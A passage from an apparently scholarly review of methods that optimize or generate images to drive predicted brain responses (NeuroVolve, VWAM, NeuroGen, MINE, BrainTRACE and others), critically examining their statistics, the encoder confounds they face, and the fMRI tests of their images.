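Hwang and colleagues conclude that their labels generally outperform the baseline, but these totals look closer to a tie. The baseline had an advantage because its photographs came from the same collection as the test photographs, and concepts missing from NSD could not be tested. Even so, the results give little reason to think that generating images identified a parcel's preference better than looking up the photographs it responded to most strongly.

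The paper reports one parcel that appears to prefer zebras, possibly because NSD contains so many pictures of zebras and giraffes. The study did not show the generated images to anyone in a scanner, so it is unknown whether they would drive the parcels harder than photographs do. The test supports the broad theme of a label but does not test the details of the images.

### Editing an image and combining regions

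A generated picture has no natural point of comparison. If it contains a face, a kitchen and warm light, a viewer can't tell which of these raised the predicted response. BrainACTIV (García Cerdas, Sartzetaki and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a diffusion model to edit a reference photograph to raise or lower the predicted response of a chosen brain region. The viewer can then compare the edited picture with the original, but the comparison is imperfect because the diffusion model may change several things at once.

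In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) also begin with an existing picture but are less concerned with preserving it. Their method converts the picture into an embedding of 12,288 numbers, which the diffusion model BLIP-Diffusion can turn back into a picture. An encoder fitted to NSD predicts brain responses directly from the embedding. The method adjusts the embedding along the gradient of the chosen target, then generates a picture from the result.

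The target can involve several regions. To activate regions i and j together, with predicted responses mᵢ and mⱼ, Chen and colleagues maximize

½(mᵢ + mⱼ) − ½|mᵢ − mⱼ|.

The target for activating regions i and j together is the smaller of their responses, mᵢ and mⱼ. If FFA is at 2 and PPA at 0.4, the target is 0.4, and only an increase in PPA can raise it. With a plain sum, a very strong response in FFA could make up for a weak one in PPA. The target for activating i while suppressing j is the smaller of mᵢ and −mⱼ.

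From a starting picture of a cat, the combined target for FFA and PPA produced human faces with buildings or other surroundings. Raising FFA and lowering PPA produced faces against plain backgrounds, and raising V1 along with FFA produced crowds of faces in bright colours and fine detail. VWAM could use the same targets without a generator, because they depend only on the predicted responses and the optimizer can follow their gradients.

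The encoder that guides the search never processes the finished picture, so it might predict a high response because of something in the embedding that the diffusion model fails to draw. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the pictures with a second encoder, which predicts responses from each picture's CLIP embedding, and the predicted responses moved in the intended directions. This check guards against faults in the first encoder's features, but both encoders were trained on the same people's scans and may share errors from those data.

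Chen and colleagues also generated 1,000 images for each of six visual regions in each of the eight NSD participants, using the same starting pictures for everyone. The 50 generated images with the highest predicted responses resembled one another more than the top 50 photographs did. Participants with similar top photographs also tended to have similar generated images, most clearly for face- and body-selective regions. Different starting pictures led to the same content, which suggests that the search is reliable but reduces the variety that an experiment might need.

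### Testing NeuroVolve images for the amygdala

The amygdala is involved in emotion and lies outside the visual cortex. Earlier researchers had optimized images for computational models of it and described the images' visual properties, but they worked only with the models. Chen and colleagues also scanned people. To make images that would work on new participants, they averaged the predictions of encoders fitted to all eight people in NSD.

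They used the second encoder to rank 72,000 photographs by predicted response, then selected the 65 highest, the 65 lowest and the 65 nearest to zero. They used NeuroVolve to change each near-zero photograph in two separate runs, one to raise the predicted response and one to lower it. They stopped each run at the first sampled step to reach 95% of the run's largest predicted change, because later images tended to converge on similar content. They made five versions at that step and kept the best according to the second encoder.

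The images with high predictions mostly showed faces with strong expressions, such as wide smiles and open mouths. Those with low predictions showed buildings, vehicles and other outdoor structures without people.

Seven new participants viewed all 325 images twice, for two seconds each, with one second between images. Chen and colleagues excluded one who moved too much, which left six. They grouped the images into blocks, each containing one kind of image, and averaged the amygdala's response to each image over participants before comparing the groups of images.

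| Comparison of amygdala responses | Result |
|---|---|
| Photographs with high predictions against near-zero photographs | Higher (p < 0.0001) |
| Photographs with low predictions against near-zero photographs | Lower (p = 0.002) |
| NeuroVolve images with high predictions against near-zero photographs | Higher (p < 0.0001) |
| NeuroVolve images with low predictions against near-zero photographs | No significant difference (p = 0.088) |
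| NeuroVolve high against NeuroVolve low | Higher (p < 0.0001) |
| NeuroVolve high against photographs with high predictions | No significant difference (p = 0.87) |
| NeuroVolve low against photographs with low predictions | No significant difference (p = 0.74) |

NeuroVolve turned photographs predicted to have little effect on the amygdala into images that activated it in people whose data were not used in the design. The encoders therefore generalized both to new people and to generated images. But the generated images raised the amygdala's response no more than photographs that could have been chosen using the same data, and the evidence that they can lower it is weak.

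The p-values also need some caution. The tests treat the images as the sample, so they assess whether the effect holds for other images of the same kind, not for other people. The block design also makes the images less independent, because all the responses in a block share the same drift in attention and signal. Based on the numbers of images and repeats, each participant saw only about ten blocks of each kind. The largest effects would probably survive a stricter analysis, but their exact p-values are not very informative.

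It is unclear how much of the effect is due to faces in general, because faces are already known to activate the amygdala and the near-zero photographs differ from the images with high predictions in many ways besides emotional expression. A set of generated neutral faces would have helped to separate the effect of emotional expression from that of faces in general.

### What a natural-image prior adds

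Shinkle argues that generators of this kind make the images harder to interpret. They are trained to produce realistic pictures, so they add whatever details realism requires. If an image for a scene area shows a street beneath a sky, the sky may increase the response, or it may be there because photographs of streets usually have one. The prior also makes noise look meaningful. When a voxel's weights mostly reflect noise, a weakly constrained search would probably produce an incoherent texture, which would at least let the viewer see that something was wrong. A diffusion model would still produce a convincing picture, because the log p(x) term in BrainDiVE's formula pulls the picture towards photographs whether or not s(x) is accurate.

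VWAM partly shares this problem, because its z-scoring gives noisy voxels full-sized targets too. A useful control for any of these methods would be to fit an encoder to shuffled brain responses and see what images result. If they look as coherent as the images obtained from the unshuffled responses, coherence is not evidence of selectivity.

Chen and colleagues' scan provides some evidence for the argument about added content. In the mid-level visual areas V4, V8 and V3CD, NeuroVolve images produced larger responses than photographs did, whether the goal was to raise or lower the amygdala's response. Because the difference appeared under both goals, it cannot reflect what the amygdala prefers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the bright colours and textures of the generated images caused it. Photographs produced larger responses in areas associated with motion, bodies and social interaction,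 perhaps because they contained more whole bodies and people doing things.

Shinkle and Lescroart also object that generators restrict the choice of network, which is only partly right. NeuroGen and BrainDiVE keep the encoder, the network that stands in for the brain, separate from the generator, so the encoder need not be generative. Hwang and colleagues say their procedure works with any encoder that takes images as input. The objection applies better to NeuroVolve, whose first encoder can use only what BLIP-Diffusion's embedding represents.

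The argument for a strong prior is that an unconstrained search tends to exploit the encoder's errors, as may have happened with Bladon and Bent's images for the face area. Keeping the search near natural images keeps it closer to the images on which the encoder's predictions have been tested. Those predictions can still be wrong, and Chen and colleagues caution that NeuroVolve may exploit errors on images unlike those the encoder was trained on.

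XDream's results count against making the prior too strong. Its images need not look like any real object, yet they activated neurons in monkeys more strongly than many photographs did. If the best stimulus for a neuron lies outside the range of photographs, a method that only produces realistic pictures will miss it. But those results concern single neurons, and an fMRI voxel pools so many neurons that its best stimulus might well be closer to an ordinary scene.

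Some researchers working with fMRI have also abandoned the prior. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* optimizes images for single voxels without requiring them to look natural, and compares the results with GAN-based images. Shinkle remarked that nobody appeared to have tested generator-based images in a scanner. This overlooks the earlier NeuroGen scan, but Shinkle is right to ask for measurements. Chen and colleagues' scan compares generated images with photographs, but includes no images made with a weaker prior. The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers used one encoder to make images under several priors, then showed them all to the same people, along with the best photographs.

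| Method | Space searched | What guides the search | Brain data needed | How researchers tested the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XDream | Codes of a flexible generator | Recorded firing rates | Responses to many images during the search | Recordings from monkey neurons |
| NeuroGen | Category and noise vector of a GAN | Predicted fMRI responses | Earlier scans | New scans |
| BrainDiVE, as used by Hwang and colleagues | Pictures emerging from a diffusion model | Predicted fMRI responses | Earlier scans | Labels compared with held-out scans |
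| BrainACTIV | Edits of a reference photograph | Predicted fMRI responses | Earlier scans | Predicted responses |
| NeuroVolve | Embeddings that a diffusion model turns into pictures | Predicted fMRI responses | Earlier scans | A second encoder, and new scans for the amygdala |
| VWAM | Fourier coefficients | Predicted fMRI responses | Earlier scans | New scans |

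## What the images reveal about selectivity

Shinkle and Lescroart began by comparing images for single voxels by eye with what neuroscientists already knew about each voxel's region. If the method had missed well-established preferences, there would be little reason to trust it on unknown ones.

### Voxels in known regions

V2 provides the clearest test, because a voxel's anatomical position predicts which part of the visual field it should respond to. Each hemisphere covers the opposite half of the visual field. Within each hemisphere, dorsal (upper) V2 covers the lower field and ventral (lower) V2 covers the upper field. A voxel in dorsal V2 of the left hemisphere should therefore respond to contrast at the lower right. Shinkle and Lescroart's images for such voxels had high-contrast patches at the lower right, and those for voxels in ventral V2 of the right hemisphere had them at the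 upper left. The images looked much like the stimuli that researchers use to map early visual areas.

The positions almost certainly come from the fitted weights, because the optimization starts from a black image with a little noise and nothing in the procedure favours one corner over another. A general bias in the films, such as more contrast near the ground, would have affected both sets of voxels alike.

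The images for voxels in the face areas OFA and FFA contained facial features, most clearly eyes and mouths. Those for scene-selective voxels, such as the ones in OPA, had elements resembling buildings, streets and ground receding into the distance. These matches are more open to interpretation than the ones in V2, where viewers only have to check whether a patch is in the expected corner. A viewer who knows that a voxel comes from a face area may see a face in two dark blobs above a third. Shinkle and Lescroart acknowledge that their description is qualitative and suggest measuring the images' features instead. Asking people who don't know the images' origin to sort them by region, in shuffled order, would also help.

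Even a correct category label can miss differences between regions in the features they favour. In *Brain Dissection*, Sarch, Tarr and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict responses to the NSD photographs, then found the parts of new photographs that contributed most to each voxel's prediction. They measured properties of those parts, including their distance from the viewer. RSC favoured distant and outdoor features, whereas OPA and PPA favoured nearby and vertical ones, and OPA also favoured indoor elements.

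A street receding into the distance is a scene, but it doesn't fit this account of OPA very well. The contrast weights may explain some of the difference, since VWAM's image shows what distinguishes an OPA voxel from cortex in general, not from RSC. The films may also have contained more streets than the photographs did. Even when an OPA image as a whole looks like a scene, we can't assume that OPA prefers every element in it.

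### Two patches outside the named regions

VWAM can also make images for voxels outside any named region. Shinkle and Lescroart found that the images for a patch of voxels in the posterior parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, looked like scenes. The patch's location corresponds to a scene-selective site that Kennedy and colleagues reported in 2024. This agreement is encouraging because VWAM fits each voxel separately and uses no information about where scene-selective sites should be.

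The title of Kennedy and colleagues' paper calls this site the key to encoding ego-motion, the viewer's own movement through the surroundings. The images can't test this directly because Inception V3 has no feature for such movement. As with hMT+, VWAM could show only what tends to accompany the movement in films. A scene-like image is therefore compatible with a preference for scenes, for motion through them, or for both.

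The second patch lies directly behind PPA. The images for its voxels contained shapes like upright bodies, similar to those in the images for the body area EBA. Shinkle and Lescroart describe this observation as new and say it needs experimental validation. The voxels may respond to bodies or to something that often accompanies people in films. Alternatively, the encoder may have fitted noise, which neighbouring voxels tend to share, so a whole cluster could show the same false preference.

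A standard body localizer, which requires no optimized images, would be a good first test. If the patch responds no more to pictures of bodies than to those of other categories, the body-like shapes are probably a product of the model. A stronger response to bodies would support body selectivity, although it wouldn't confirm the particular shapes in the images. Shinkle and Lescroart did not search every voxel outside the named regions, so there may be more such patches, both real and spurious.

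### Networks trained only on brain responses

VWAM takes its features from a network trained to classify objects, so the eyes in an FFA image could come from the network's training rather than from the brain. Khosla and Wehbe, in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, avoided this problem by starting with random weights and training every layer to predict fMRI responses. Their article appeared in June 2026, but Sarch and colleagues were already following its procedure in 2023.

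Khosla and Wehbe used about 35,000 NSD photographs and the responses of four people. They trained separate networks for FFA, EBA, RSC and the visual word form area (VWFA), which responds to written words. Each voxel has a map of position weights sₚ and a list of feature weights w_c, and its predicted response is, apart from a constant,

r = Σₚ sₚ Σ_c w_c A_c(p),

where A_c(p) is the activation of channel c at position p. A voxel therefore has the same preferred features at every position, and the map only determines how much each position counts. This takes far fewer weights than VWAM's approach, which allows a voxel to prefer one feature on the left and another on the right. The networks reached about 65% of the noise ceiling, roughly as good as a comparable network trained on ImageNet.

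They then optimized images for five randomly selected voxels in each region, starting from three different noise patterns per voxel. They used only random shifts, rotations and rescaling, with no image generator.

| Region | What the images contained |
|---|---|
| FFA | Face-like arrangements of large and small circles |
| EBA | Elongated curved shapes, loosely like arms or legs |
| VWFA | Lines and curves like the strokes of letters |
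| RSC | Window-like shapes with straight edges |

The voxels were selected at random, so those with incoherent images were as likely to appear as any others, which makes this better evidence than hand-picked examples. Faces also appeared without training on object categories, so ImageNet training is probably not the only source of the facial features in VWAM's images for FFA.

Khosla and Wehbe also applied two GAN-based methods, including NeuroGen's, to the same networks. The GAN images were easier to recognize and again matched each region's known category. The encoder was the same, so the added realism must come from the generator or the search through its codes and is not further evidence about the brain. Khosla and Wehbe still consider both kinds of image useful.

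Another of their experiments shows that even the simpler images need careful interpretation. They removed every photograph labelled as containing a person and trained new networks for FFA and EBA on the remaining 17,325. To see what these networks responded to, they used a separate collection of photographs in which every pixel had a label. For each voxel, they marked the image areas that activated it most and measured how much those areas overlapped with each labelled concept. They divided the shared area by the total area covered by either, and counted a score above 0.04 as a match.

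Heads were the best match for 2,192 FFA voxels in the original network and still for 1,935 in the network trained without people, although the median overlap fell from about 0.13 to 0.08. The optimized images appear to have changed more. Khosla and Wehbe's examples for two randomly selected FFA voxels from the new network contain concentric circles instead of face-like arrangements.

People would probably not guess from the concentric circles alone that heads were the best match in photographs, and the original face-like images might lead them to conclude wrongly that the encoder needed pictures of people to learn this preference. Khosla and Wehbe argue that FFA responds to general visual patterns that faces happen to contain, such as particular arrangements of circles. Earlier findings that concentric patterns strongly activate FFA support this view. The experiment doesn't show that face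 selectivity can develop in a person who has never seen a face, because the training data came from the brains of people who had seen faces all their lives.

Khosla and Wehbe trained one network on 28,910 voxels from across higher ventral visual cortex. Its units matched heads, signboards, skin, food and a few scene elements, but none of the thousands of other concepts in the collection. They suggest that researchers may already know all the main categories for which this part of the brain is selective, though they allow that the photographs, the labels and the resolution of fMRI could all have kept them from detecting others. If they are right, methods such as VWAM are more likely to find familiar preferences in new places than entirely new categories.

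### What people can predict from an optimized image

A preferred image is useful only if it helps a viewer predict how the voxel or unit will respond to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on an artificial network in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They made their images with the 2017 method on which VWAM is based.

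Participants saw reference images for one channel of Inception V1 and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either optimized images or photographs that produced extreme activations. In the first experiment, ten participants saw nine references that strongly activated the channel and nine that did the opposite. A second experiment with 23 participants also tested smaller sets of references.

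| References shown | Correct with optimized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine highest and nine lowest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine highest and nine lowest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One highest, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Participants who saw no references scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The optimized images therefore conveyed some information, but photographs conveyed more. With photographs, people were also about 3.7 seconds faster on the questions they answered correctly, and more confident. Experts in neural networks did no better than other participants. Participants did only slightly better on channels the researchers had picked for their interpretable images than on random ones, and the difference was not significant.

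The bottom row of the table most closely matches how people usually view VWAM's results, with one image per voxel and no example of what the voxel responds to least. Viewers in that condition were correct 64% of the time, only 14 percentage points above chance. Borowski and colleagues had also made the task easy by choosing new photographs from the two extremes, and most pairs of photographs would differ less. Publishing several images per voxel, along with images that minimize its predicted response, would probably help.

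One objection is that the comparison favours photographs, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how a network behaves on natural images. This is a good reply if the goal is prediction, but predicting a response is easier than finding its cause. If all the photographs that activate a channel show dogs on grass, a participant could choose correctly by looking for grass, even when the channel responds only to dogs.

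Fel and colleagues' experiment with partly covered photographs comes closer to testing causes. The 2017 method also did poorly there, but MACO images helped, so better optimization can make the images more useful.

Neither experiment used brain data, but Borowski and colleagues' task would suit voxels well. Participants could see either a voxel's VWAM images or the photographs that produced its strongest measured responses, then choose which of two new photographs had produced the larger response in the scanner. Hwang and colleagues found that labels made from generated images and from photographs performed about equally well, which suggests that the photographs would be a strong baseline for voxels too.

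### When the image and ordinary behaviour come apart

People can also misread an image because it reflects behaviour that never occurs with natural pictures. In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone can alter a network so that a unit's optimized image shows an arbitrary pattern, while the unit responds to ordinary photographs as before. A simple way to see how this could work is to write the unit's response as

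u(x) = (1 − d(x)) · a(x) + d(x) · b(x),

where d(x) is 0 for photographs and 1 for the kinds of image that occur during optimization. Every test with photographs would measure a, but the optimization would maximize b.

Nobody has tampered with VWAM's encoder in this way, but the shortage of training data leaves room for a similar gap. Let n be a list of weights whose dot product with the features of every 2-second window in the training films is zero. For each of these windows,

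(w + n) · f = w · f + n · f = w · f,

so w and w + n predict the responses to the training films equally well. They may still lead to different optimized images, because the features of an optimized image needn't resemble those of any film window.

Because features far outnumber windows, n can lie anywhere in a space of at least 74,400 dimensions. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, so it sets n to zero. This is a sensible mathematical convention, but the scans provide no evidence that a voxel's responses follow it.

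### Correlated features

The choice of n concerns patterns that never appeared in the films. Another problem is that some features appeared together in the films, so the regression can't precisely determine which of them a voxel responds to.

Suppose a voxel responds only to faces. Feature 1 measures faces and feature 2 measures upper bodies, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 in the films because most faces come with a body. Let both features have a mean of zero and a sum of squares of 100, and let the voxel's response equal feature 1 exactly. Ridge regression with α = 100 then has to solve

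200w₁ + 80w₂ = 100
80w₁ + 200w₂ = 80.

The solution is w₁ = 0.40 for the face feature and w₂ = 0.24 for the body feature. The body feature gets more than half the weight of the face feature, even though bodies have no effect on the voxel. Without the penalty, the weights would be 1 and 0. As the penalty grows, the ratio of the body weight to the face weight approaches 0.8, the correlation between the two features.

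An optimizer that uses these weights will add a body to the image because this increases the predicted response. The image will make it seem plausible that the voxel prefers people to isolated faces. The encoder will still predict responses to ordinary films well.

*Feature Visualization* claims that optimization isolates the causes of a unit's activation, but this claim is weaker for the brain. In an artificial network, optimization follows the actual connections that produce the activation. For a voxel, it follows an encoder's weights, which are estimated from films and mix features that drive the voxel with features that accompany them. Optimization can show which features the encoder uses, but identifying which of them drive the voxel requires images in which those features occur separately.

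### Changing parts of a photograph

One way to separate features is to start from a photograph and change only part of it. Feature accentuation, which Hamblin and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this by optimization. It starts from a photograph instead of noise or uniform grey, and increases the chosen response while keeping the picture close to the original. A simplified version of the target is

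a(x) − λ · D(x, x₀),

where x₀ is the photograph, D measures how far the picture has moved from it, and λ sets the cost of moving. In a photograph of a person on a street, the method might exaggerate the face for one unit and the windows behind it for another. The viewer can see which part of a familiar scene matters and what the unit responds to in it.

Feature accentuation applied to a voxel would still depend on the encoder's weights, so in the example above it would strengthen the body as well as the face. It makes the encoder's behaviour easier to understand, but it doesn't correct a mistaken weight.

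In *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026) describe the features in words and then test them by editing photographs. Their method, MINE, uses LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. LLaVA represents a picture as a series of tokens, each a list of numbers that can be translated roughly into words. An encoder trained on NSD learns which tokens to use for each voxel.

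For a given voxel and photograph, MINE proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates how much each token contributed to the predicted response and keeps the top 50.
2. It translates each of these tokens into the ten words that fit it best, which gives 500 words with repetitions.
3. A language model summarizes the words in a short description of the feature, such as a person's glasses or a snowy slope.
4. An image-editing model removes that feature from a photograph with a high response, or adds it to one with a low response.
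5. The encoder predicts the response to the edited picture.

Grosbard and colleagues measure how much of the difference between two photographs the feature explains. If x is the photograph with the high response, x′ the one with the low response, and x′ + f the second photograph with the feature added, the measure is

(h(x′ + f) − h(x′)) / (h(x) − h(x′)),

where h is the predicted response. Suppose the two photographs have predicted responses of 2.0 and 0.2, and adding a dog's face raises the second to 1.1. The result is 0.9 / 1.8, or 0.5, so the dog's face accounts for half the difference.

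Features from the top tokens scored significantly higher on this measure than features from random tokens. Adding and removing the top-token features also shifted the predicted response in the expected directions. Grosbard and colleagues also tested the method on artificial neurons whose preferences they had set in advance, and it recovered those preferences.

Grosbard and colleagues then combined the descriptions into a profile for each voxel. The profiles for FFA all involved faces or people, but one emphasized uniforms, another hair and glasses, and a third close-up animal faces. Edits based on a voxel's whole profile raised its predicted response more than edits based on features from a single photograph. This comparison is somewhat circular and would be fairer with new photographs, because the profiles drew on the earlier edits that had worked best and were tested on the same low-response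 photographs.

Some of the profiles also seem to reflect the photographs used for training. One PPA voxel's profile combines winter sports and snowy landscapes with kitchen and bathroom fixtures. The voxel could prefer both, but the mixture might equally reflect what NSD contains. Grosbard and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is causal for the model but only correlational for the brain, because the edits change the encoder's predictions and nobody has measured the brain's responses to the edited pictures.

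### Strong activation and representation

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, argue that a strong response to a concept doesn't show that a region represents it. The region may respond to a colour, background, pose or other object that usually appears with the concept. They direct this argument mainly at what they call activation maximization, meaning methods that search for voxels with high responses to a given concept. Those methods don't optimize an image, but the argument also applies to VWAM, because a body-like image shows only that the encoder predicts a strong response.

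The BrainTRACE system tests each concept against two kinds of alternative. A language model generates related concepts, such as "beach" or "man fishing" when the concept is "person surfing", and an image generator makes pictures of them. An image-editing model also removes the concept from pictures that show it, leaving the rest much the same. To remove text, for example, it replaces the writing on a sign with shapes or paint. An encoder fitted to NSD then predicts each voxel's response to all the pictures.

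BrainTRACE calculates two specificity scores for each voxel and averages them. The first is the average response to pictures of the concept minus the average response to the ten related pictures that activate the voxel most. The second takes the response to each picture of the concept and subtracts the response to whichever edited version of that picture activates the voxel most. If the voxel's response is 2.0 to a picture of a surfer, 1.9 to the same picture without the surfboard, and 0.6 to the picture without the person, the second score for that picture is only 0.1. The voxel's strong response to surfing would then depend little on the surfboard.

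Golbari and colleagues tested 260 concepts on one NSD participant, using an earlier method that selects voxels by their predicted response. About 70–73% of the regions it found had negative specificity scores. One example was a region for surfing, which probably responded to water, people or body posture. With BrainTRACE, which selects voxels by specificity and withholds concepts with negative scores on the training pictures, false positives fell to 23% and true positives rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. If these figures are shares of all 260 concepts, about 37% of the regions that BrainTRACE accepted still failed the final test.

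The high failure rate depends partly on how strict the test is. Suppose a voxel's responses to ten alternatives vary randomly around an average. The highest of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, so a voxel can respond more to the concept than to most alternatives and still get a negative score. Golbari and colleagues count such a voxel as a false positive, whereas a traditional localizer, which compares averages, might count it as selective. Both can be right, because a region that responds more to faces than to most things may still respond as strongly to a few things that aren't faces.

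The older method also does better on real scans than the failure rate suggests. For each method's 50 best concepts, Golbari and colleagues compared measured responses to NSD photographs of the concept with those to photographs of related concepts. The average specificity was 0.27 for the older method and 0.71 for BrainTRACE. On generated pictures, using predicted responses, the older method scored −0.44. The edited pictures have only predicted responses, so an error in the encoder could change whether a region passes or fails.

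Golbari and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about what such tests can establish. The project's web page is titled *From Activation to Causality* and uses the term causal testing, whereas the current paper uses the term specificity. The newer wording is more accurate, because a region that passes is specific only compared with the alternatives the language model happened to suggest. The system did recover known regions. The expected areas contained 99% of the 100 highest-ranked voxels for bodies, 90% for faces, 74% for places and 99% for words.

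BrainTRACE also found evidence for finer concepts, including hands, tools, animal faces and handwritten text. This seems to conflict with Khosla and Wehbe's suggestion that only a few categories matter, but the two studies use different criteria. Khosla and Wehbe looked for the concept that best matched each unit across many photographs, while BrainTRACE looked for voxels that respond more to a chosen concept than to close alternatives. A voxel in a body area could match bodies best overall and still respond more to hands than to legs.

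MINE's profile for EBA emphasizes people doing sports, particularly surfing and skiing. Golbari and colleagues' surfing example shows why that profile needs further testing, since both studies used NSD and surfing always combines people, movement and water. VWAM's patch behind PPA needs further testing for the same reason. Researchers could edit photographs of people standing in streets, removing the people in one version and replacing them with upright objects such as lamp posts in another. The patch's measured response should fall in both versions if it responds to bodies, but the lamp posts should restore much of the response if it responds to upright shapes.

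## Whether the images drive measured brain responses

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used an encoding model to make images that pushed neural activity beyond its usual range. They recorded from V4, an area midway along the visual hierarchy, in macaque monkeys. Their model predicted the firing at each recording site from a single layer of an artificial network. They kept the model's parameters fixed, optimized images for chosen sites, and showed those images to the monkeys.

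They had two goals. The first, which they called stretch, was to find an image that raised one site's firing rate well above the highest rate that occurs naturally. The second was to control a population of 5 to 40 sites independently, for example by making one site highly active while its neighbours stayed quiet. Suppose one image gives three sites responses of 3, 1 and 1, and another gives them 6, 5 and 5. The second image stretches the first site further but isolates it less, so the first site's softmax share, the measure introduced earlier for the hartebeest and the impala, is 0.79 for the first image and 0.58 for the second.

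The images pushed targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels of activity. Control over whole populations was less complete, and Bashivan and colleagues describe it as unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

Both goals are harder than getting a visual area to respond at all, which almost any visible picture will do. We can judge scans of people by four standards:

1. The image raises the region's response above a baseline, such as the response to a blank screen or an ordinary photograph.
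2. The region responds more to its own images than to images optimized for other regions.
3. The region responds more to optimized images than to the natural images that drive it best.
4. The image raises one region's response without equally raising that of a region with similar preferences.

An image can meet one of these standards and fail another. If FFA responds at 1.2 to the images generated for it, 0.8 to images generated for a body area and 1.5 to the best photographs of faces, its images meet the second standard but not the third. In V4, stretching a site's response meets the third standard, and population control addresses the fourth.

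### VWAM images compared with those for other regions

Shinkle and Lescroart scanned two men and two women as they looked at VWAM images for V3, LO, FFA, EBA and RSC. Participants fixed their eyes on a central dot while attending to the pictures. Each run contained 100 images, with ten blank grey screens mixed in and more blank periods at the start and end to establish a baseline.

In Experiment 2, each participant saw images made from their own encoding models, and Shinkle and Lescroart report results for two people. In Experiment 3, the researchers averaged the predicted responses of four people, made one set of images from the average, and showed it to four other people. The table shows where a region responded more to the images made for it than to those made for the other regions.

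| Region | Experiment 2, participant 1 | Experiment 2, participant 2 | Experiment 3, four participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Not significant | Not significant | Significant |
| LO | Not significant | Not significant | Not higher |
| FFA | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| EBA | Significant | Not significant | Significant |
| RSC | Significant | Not significant | Higher, not significant |

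In Experiment 2, a region's own images produced the highest average response in four of the five regions in each participant, but often by a margin too small to be significant.

The paper does not give the number of images per region, but the statistics imply it. An independent-samples t-test on two sets of n images has 2n − 2 degrees of freedom, so the reported 18 degrees of freedom imply ten images in each set. For sets of this size,

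t = d · √(n/2) = 2.24d,

where d is the difference between the two average responses, divided by the standard deviation within a set. The threshold for significance was t = 2.101, so the difference had to be at least 0.94 standard deviations, which is large. A true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time. The nonsignificant results could therefore reflect too few images rather than images that didn't work.

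Shinkle's dissertation instead describes a paired test with 19 degrees of freedom, which implies 20 pairs. Its caption also describes a comparison between the target region and the next most active region, whereas the paper compares one region's responses to different sets of images. The paper's comparison is the better test of selectivity, and the two can give different results. If LO responds strongly to everything, it might respond more than RSC does to RSC's images, even though RSC responds more to those images than to any others.

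The overall pattern in Experiment 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the images had no selective effect, a region's own set would rank first out of five about one time in five. Assuming the regions are independent, this would happen in at least four of five regions less than 1% of the time. Related regions are not fully independent, so the true probability is somewhat higher, but both participants showed this pattern.

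An image can meet the second standard even if its details don't affect the brain's response. Ordinary localizer photographs of faces, bodies and scenes should pass the same test in FFA, EBA and RSC. To pass, an FFA image needs only enough of a face to activate FFA more than a scene-like image does. Testing whether its particular eyes, colours and textures matter would require comparing it with other pictures of faces.

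The comparison also matches what VWAM optimizes, because with contrast weights it maximizes a difference between regions rather than the response of one region. An image could therefore activate its target region more than the images made for other regions do, but less than a well-chosen photograph would. Experiments 2 and 3 included no photographs.

### Images made from other people's data

Experiment 3 shows that the preferences in the images are not specific to one person. The responses were about as large as in Experiment 2, so making images from a participant's own data had no obvious advantage. Averaging over people may have compensated for the loss of individual detail, because averaging four encoders halves the random error in the weights if their errors are independent and similar in size.

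V3 reached significance here, although it had not for either participant in Experiment 2. Its images in Experiment 2 had high contrast across the whole visual field, and a similar pattern would drive V3 without small features having to line up with one person's receptive fields. Averaging the responses of four viewers also reduces noise. The test had 18 degrees of freedom, so its sample was the images rather than the people, as in the NeuroVolve tests.

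The abstract claims that the images "reliably drive activity in targeted regions" in low- and high-level areas and across participants. This describes FFA well, since its images passed every test. EBA's images passed two of three. LO's images never reached significance and did not rank first in Experiment 3, and the claim about low-level areas depends on V3 in that experiment. "Drive" also claims more than the evidence supports, because the reported tests compare sets of optimized images with one another. They show that a region responds more to some of these images than to others, but not that its response is unusually strong.

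Even so, these results are a success for the encoder. Shinkle and Lescroart fitted it to films of natural scenes, then used it to make still images that look quite different from film frames. Its prediction errors on such images could easily have erased the differences between regions, but in FFA and EBA they mostly did not.

### Generated images compared with photographs

Shinkle overlooked the NeuroGen scanning study, *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023), which was published two years before the dissertation. Six new participants each had two scans. The first used images chosen or generated with a group model, the average of the encoders for the eight people in NSD. The targets were EBA, FFA1 (one of two patches that make up FFA) and VWFA1 (part of the visual word form area).

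For each target, the team prepared four sets of 40 images. They chose two sets from 72,000 photographs, one with the highest predicted responses and one with predictions close to average. They used NeuroGen to generate the other two, one aiming for the highest predicted responses and one for close to average. Participants saw each image for two seconds, in blocks of one kind of image, and pressed a button when an image repeated.

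In all three target regions, both photographs and generated images meant to maximize the response produced more activity than those meant to produce an average response. NeuroGen therefore meets the first standard, with a stricter baseline than a blank screen. It does not meet the third standard in any region. Generated images produced responses similar to those for the best photographs in FFA1 and EBA, and weaker responses in VWFA1. The VWFA1 result is probably due to the generator, which produced objects that usually carry text, such as speedometers and bottles, but could not produce readable words.

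The third standard becomes harder to meet as the collection of photographs grows. If predicted responses followed a normal distribution, the best 40 photographs out of 1,000 would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best 40 out of 72,000 about 3.5. A generated image might produce a stronger response than the first group but not the second. Any claim that optimized images outperform natural ones therefore depends on how many natural images the researchers searched, and the comparison in NeuroGen was demanding.

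For the second scan, the team built a personal encoder for each participant by adjusting the weights of the eight NSD encoders to fit that person's first scan. This took about 2% of the data needed to build an NSD encoder. The team used the personal encoders to make and select new images for FFA1. Each participant then saw images made for them, images made for other participants, and images from the group model.

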